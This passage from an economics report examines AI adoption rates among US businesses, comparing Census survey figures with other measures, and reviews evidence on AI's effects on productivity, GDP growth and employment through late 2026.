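In September 2025, Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a chart of Census data in which AI adoption at businesses with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Goldman's 8 September edition, published at almost the same time, showed overall adoption rising only from 9.2% to 9.7%. Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs also comes to cool down AI* (2025) cited both and suggested that large companies were becoming disillusioned with AI.

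The evidence for a retreat was weak. Large businesses made up about 2.2% of the roughly 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025, or about 440 companies. In a sample that small, chance alone can easily move a single result by two percentage points or more. Sløk's chart averaged six surveys, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The Bureau had also replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, just as the decline began, so part of the decline may reflect a different set of companies.

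The Bureau dropped the old question two months later, so there is no way to know whether that measure would have recovered. Under the new measure, the rate at large businesses rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October, which is evidence against the idea that companies tried AI and abandoned it.

### Why other measures are higher

Most other surveys find far more AI use than the Census Bureau does. They count different things, and several cover mainly large companies.

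| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, December 2025 | Businesses using AI in any function | 18% |
| Goldman's bankers, autumn 2025 | The bankers' client companies that use AI | 37% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

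The large size of the bankers' clients cannot fully explain Goldman's 37% figure, because only about 12% of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Bureau at the time that they used AI in production. According to Business Insider, the bankers expected adoption among their clients, not American businesses as a whole, to reach 50% the next year and 74% within three years.

Allen compared the 18%, 41% and 78% figures and concluded that the biggest reason they differ is probably that the surveys sample different groups and count different things. The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey, which asks executives and weights each company by its number of employees.

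But weighting cannot explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. Only about 30% of even the largest businesses in the Census data reported using AI that winter, so giving them more weight would still leave the total far below 78%. The Atlanta figure is still 69% without weights. The remaining difference must come largely from the questions and from who answers them. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, which is likely to bring more uses to mind. Allen also suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

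Firms that answer yes in these surveys may also use AI very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

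That survey supplies the data for Harvard's tracker, where the share of workers using generative AI was 40.5% in August 2026, almost the same as nine months earlier. Over the same period, the Census adoption rate for businesses rose by about five points. Both figures can be right if the new adopters are mostly small businesses with few workers, or if managers are only now reporting tools their staff already used. In either case, the rise in the business adoption rate overstates how much AI use at work has grown.

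Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, measures AI adoption from payments rather than surveys. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts Ramp's figure for September 2026 at 55.9%, based on data from more than 85,000 businesses. A business counts as an adopter if it pays for any AI product during the month, even one employee's subscription. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of "all businesses", but it covers only businesses in Ramp's data, which may not resemble the rest. It also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, which lowers the figure even for Ramp's own customers.

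Allen considers the BTOS the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, because its sample closely resembles the actual mix of large and small firms. The higher figures better indicate how many workers have access to AI or use it.

### When might half of businesses use AI?

If adoption kept rising by 7.6 percentage points a year, as it did from December 2025 to December 2026, it would go from 25.0% to half of all businesses in another 3.3 years, in early 2030. Goldman's economists found that productivity took off when adoption of the electric motor and the personal computer reached that level.

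The date depends heavily on which months' growth rate is used. At the May to November 2026 rate, about 11 percentage points a year, adoption would reach half in early 2029. At the slower rate of the preceding winter and spring, it would take until about 2032. Adoption of a new technology also usually speeds up and then slows, as the remaining businesses are the ones with the least use for it. A business counts as a user if it has used AI for anything in the past two weeks, which is a much lower bar than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

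## Has AI shown up in productivity, GDP and jobs?

By December 2026, AI had set off an investment boom and probably caused some job losses. It had not clearly raised national productivity, although studies find large gains on particular tasks.

### Task gains and national productivity

In mid-2025 the average productivity gain in the tracker's academic studies was 23% and the median was 16%, according to Lichtenberg. The gains that companies reported were higher, with an average of 29% and a median of 30%. In the May 2026 edition the academic average was still 23%, while the company figure was 33%. The academic average had been 25% in April 2024, so it hardly changed in two years when AI models improved rapidly. Studies take a long time to appear, and many of these probably tested models that few people still use.

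In March 2026, Goldman's Ronnie Walker found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy. Walker also tallied what companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, said about AI on their fourth-quarter earnings calls. According to *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 70% discussed AI and 54% linked it to productivity or efficiency, but only 10% quantified its effect on a specific use and 1% its effect on earnings. Among companies that reported productivity figures for particular tasks, the median gain was about 30%, mainly in customer support and software development.

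Gains this large can be hard to see in national figures. Suppose 40% of workers, about the share in Harvard's survey, use generative AI for tasks that fill a tenth of their time. AI then affects 4% of all working hours. If workers get 23% more done per hour on those tasks, the same work takes about 19% less time, which saves less than 0.8% of all hours. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth, provided that workers used all the saved time productively. Official productivity growth often changes by more than that from one quarter to the next.

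Workers' own estimates are somewhat higher. A chart by Apollo (2026), based on the same survey, puts the time saved by generative AI at 1.4% to 1.8% of all hours worked in late 2024 and 2025. But workers can only guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and saved time does not raise output if they spend it on a longer break.

Gains of this size would also be hard to detect by comparing industries. If adopting AI makes firms 2% more productive, an industry with an adoption rate 20 percentage points higher than another's would see productivity rise by only 0.4% more. Walker's result is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The result may also depend on the data, since another of Apollo's charts showed a positive correlation between adoption and productivity growth.

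Goldman's economists acknowledge that companies may report their AI gains selectively, which could make the collected gains much too high. Suppose 20 companies try AI in customer support, and ten gain 30% while ten gain nothing. If only the successful ones give investors a number, the average reported gain is 30%, but the true average is 15%. Nine in ten S&P 500 companies give no figure, so this kind of selection could have a large effect. Executives may also overestimate their gains in good faith. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives at US firms, found that measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived.

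### Evidence from the Federal Reserve and from executives

US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but economists at the Federal Reserve doubt that AI is the main reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but they think it will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it largely misses the faster adoption that followed.

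In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Nearly half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people.

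American executives are more optimistic and expect a gain of 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. Goldman's forecast for 2027, the first year of its expected boost, is only 0.1 points, but the bank deducts gains that other technology would have brought anyway. Executives know their own firms well, but most are predicting an effect they have not yet seen. American employees disagree with executives about jobs and expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

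### Why AI spending adds so little to GDP

Spending on AI can raise GDP long before anyone becomes more productive by using it. When a company builds a data center, the work of construction workers and electricians counts toward GDP even if the data center never runs a useful program. But the effect on growth is much smaller than the spending because most of the equipment is imported.

Suppose an American company builds a $100 million data center, spending $80 million on imported chips and servers and $20 million on American labor and materials. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $20 million, because GDP covers only production inside the country and statisticians therefore subtract imports. If the data center later helps American firms produce more with the same staff, that extra output raises both GDP and productivity, wherever the chips came from.

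For this reason, Walker expected AI spending to add about 1.5 percentage points to the growth of business investment in 2026 but only 0.1 to 0.2 points to GDP growth. The tracker's investment figures fit that estimate. In the December 2026 edition, annual AI hardware investment exceeded its 2022 level by 2.1% of GDP, or about half a point for each year since. If four fifths of the increase was spent on imports, as in the example, the investment would have added about 0.1 points a year to GDP growth.

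Other estimates are higher, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Period | Contribution to GDP growth (points) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, March 2026 | 2026 | 0.1–0.2 | AI investment after subtracting imports |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | Current | About 0.1 | AI investment after subtracting imports |
| Goldman, November 2026 | 2027 | 0.2 | AI investment without semiconductors |
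| Goldman, November 2026 | 2027 | 0.6 | AI investment with semiconductors |
| Apollo, November 2026 | Last three quarters | 1.3 | AI investment before subtracting imports |

Goldman gave two figures for 2027 because official statistics on business investment undercount semiconductors, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The figure without semiconductors looks closer to the bank's estimates for 2026. The bank expected annualized AI spending in the United States to rise from over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion at the end of 2027, nearly 4% of GDP.

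Apollo's figure comes from Torsten Sløk (2026), who wrote in *The Daily Spark* that AI investment had added 1.3 points to GDP growth over three quarters, or about 65% of the total, led by software and computers. He noted that the figure does not subtract imports and that the net boost was "likely somewhat smaller". Goldman's estimates suggest it was much smaller.

The 65% compares investment before subtracting imports with GDP growth after subtracting them. Without the AI boom, imports would also have been lower, so GDP growth would have fallen by less than 65%. Sløk's figure is useful for judging how much of the demand for equipment and software comes from AI, while Goldman's is a better guide to how much American production depends on it. Neither shows what companies would otherwise have done with the money they spent on AI.

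### Will the spending pay off?

Goldman's Jan Hatzius wrote in October 2026 that the AI boom's boost to growth would peak in late 2026 or early 2027, though he did not expect investment to fall. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so spending can stay high without adding to growth. If AI investment rises from 2% of GDP to 3%, it adds up to one percentage point to growth that year, before subtracting imports, but it adds nothing further if it then stays at 3%.

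In its November outlook, Goldman forecast that global AI investment would rise most as a share of GDP in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The boost from building data centers would then start to fade in 2027, the same year Goldman expects AI to begin lifting productivity.

Investment also affects the economy through financial markets. Goldman estimated that gains in AI-related stocks had made consumers wealthier and added 0.4 points to their spending growth over the past year, equal to 0.25% of GDP, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. This boost is larger than the bank's estimate of the direct contribution from AI investment, and it could reverse if those stocks fall. Borrowing for AI and large government deficits have also helped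 push up long-term interest rates in developed economies. Hatzius estimated that the rise in rates would reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6% if it lasted.

Sløk wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Profit margins at the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large technology companies including Nvidia and Microsoft, rose from about 15% in early 2023 to 25% in early 2026, while margins at the other S&P 500 companies stayed near 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was also flat at those other companies. Sløk added that the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, showed no lift from AI.

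Flat margins are weak evidence about productivity. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut premiums, so customers benefit instead of shareholders. Total factor productivity is a more direct measure, but an effect of a few tenths of a point could easily go undetected. Sløk also wrote that mainstream companies were pulling back from AI spending. The Census adoption rate kept rising that autumn, although it does not measure how much each company spends.

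Hatzius and Sløk disagree more about the future than about the present. Hatzius expects the investment to "ultimately" raise productivity and profits across the economy, without specifying when. He expects part of the gain to come through disruption in the labor market, which would hurt the economy at first. Sløk is less sure of the gains. He thinks AI models will become cheap and widely available, but that ordinary companies may find it hard to use them to increase revenue, because business decisions depend mostly on judgment. In July he had acknowledged that gains might come slowly, as companies dealt with regulation, data protection and changes to how they work.

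### How the findings on jobs changed

In mid-2025 Goldman's economists found no significant effect of AI on most labor market measures. Unemployment in occupations exposed to AI was back in line with the rest of the economy, although employment growth was weak in a few areas such as call centers. In March 2026 Walker still found only a small and statistically insignificant link between AI adoption and the labor market as a whole.

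A month later Elsie Peng, another Goldman economist, estimated that AI had reduced US employment by a net 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year. Peng separated occupations in which AI can do most of the core tasks, such as insurance claims clerks and bill collectors, from those in which it helps with some tasks but people remain essential, such as lawyers and physicians (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*). Peng estimated that AI had removed about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and added about 9,000 by making others more productive.

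Peng inferred these job losses from a regression, which estimates how employment varies with exposure to AI, rather than counting them directly. The estimate can be wrong if the exposed occupations would have grown more slowly even without AI. Goldman's economists thought the true loss was probably smaller, because the analysis did not fully include hiring for data centers or the extra demand that comes when AI lowers costs. Even at 16,000 a month, the loss would be about 190,000 jobs a year, or roughly 0.1% of the workforce.

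The burden falls mainly on young people. In the occupations where AI can most easily replace workers, the unemployment gap between people under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 had widened sharply compared with the years before the pandemic, and the pay gap had also widened.

The estimate of net job losses fell from 16,000 a month in April to 11,000 in May. Lichtenberg attributes the improvement to data-center construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month, rather than to a slowdown in the replacement of office workers. Those 9,000 jobs alone would have reduced the estimate to 7,000, so either losses elsewhere had grown or the April estimate already included some of the construction jobs.

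By October Hatzius was reporting that, outside manufacturing, industries with higher AI adoption had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. The link was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but the effect could still be small. Goldman's economists had written in August that the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October they saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services as well as technology, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, working mostly with evidence up to June, called the labor market effects small and somewhat mixed.

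### Layoffs and construction jobs

Companies announced 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to the December edition of the tracker. Data-center construction has added an estimated 319,000 jobs since 2022. The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give AI's net effect on jobs.

The layoff figure is a running total of announcements, so it still includes someone who lost a job in 2023 and found another three months later. The construction figure compares current employment with the general trend, so an electrician who worked on a data center in 2024 and has since left the trade does not add to it. Most of the construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can take them.

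The layoffs came in a burst. The total was 136,000 at the end of April 2026 and rose by about 72,000 over the next six months, but the monthly number had dropped to about 1,200 by October. Goldman's economists wrote in their outlook for 2027 that a wave of AI layoffs had not yet arrived. They expected hiring and firing to stay low through 2027 and AI to displace more workers after that, as Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

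Announced layoffs had therefore almost stopped in the same month that Hatzius reported the link between adoption and weaker employment. If AI is weakening employment, it is probably doing so mainly by slowing hiring. Walker had found some support for this in March. Companies that mentioned AI when discussing their workforce had cut job openings by 12% over the previous year, compared with 8% for all companies.

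### Is AI the cause?

Industries that use a lot of AI differ from others in many ways that affect employment. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may still be correcting for it. Higher interest rates hurt some industries more than others. A struggling company may also adopt AI to cut costs, in which case the weak employment came first.

Evidence from individual companies suggests the opposite. *Jevons Paradox* (Sløk, 2026) cites a Ramp study of 21,559 US firms, in which firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10% over the following two years. All of the growth came from firms that used AI heavily, and their entry-level jobs rose by about 12%. This doesn't prove that AI caused the hiring either, since a thriving company has money for both new software and new staff. Both findings could be true, because firms that use AI could take customers from competitors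 that don't, and grow while employment in their industry shrinks.

Productivity data could help show whether AI is replacing workers. If it were, productivity should rise in the industries that use AI most, because they could produce as much with fewer people. Walker found no such pattern in March 2026, seven months before Hatzius reported the link with employment. Weak hiring without higher productivity would suggest that demand had slowed, or that managers were hiring less because they expected AI to do the work later. Walker saw early signs of such caution in companies' earnings calls.
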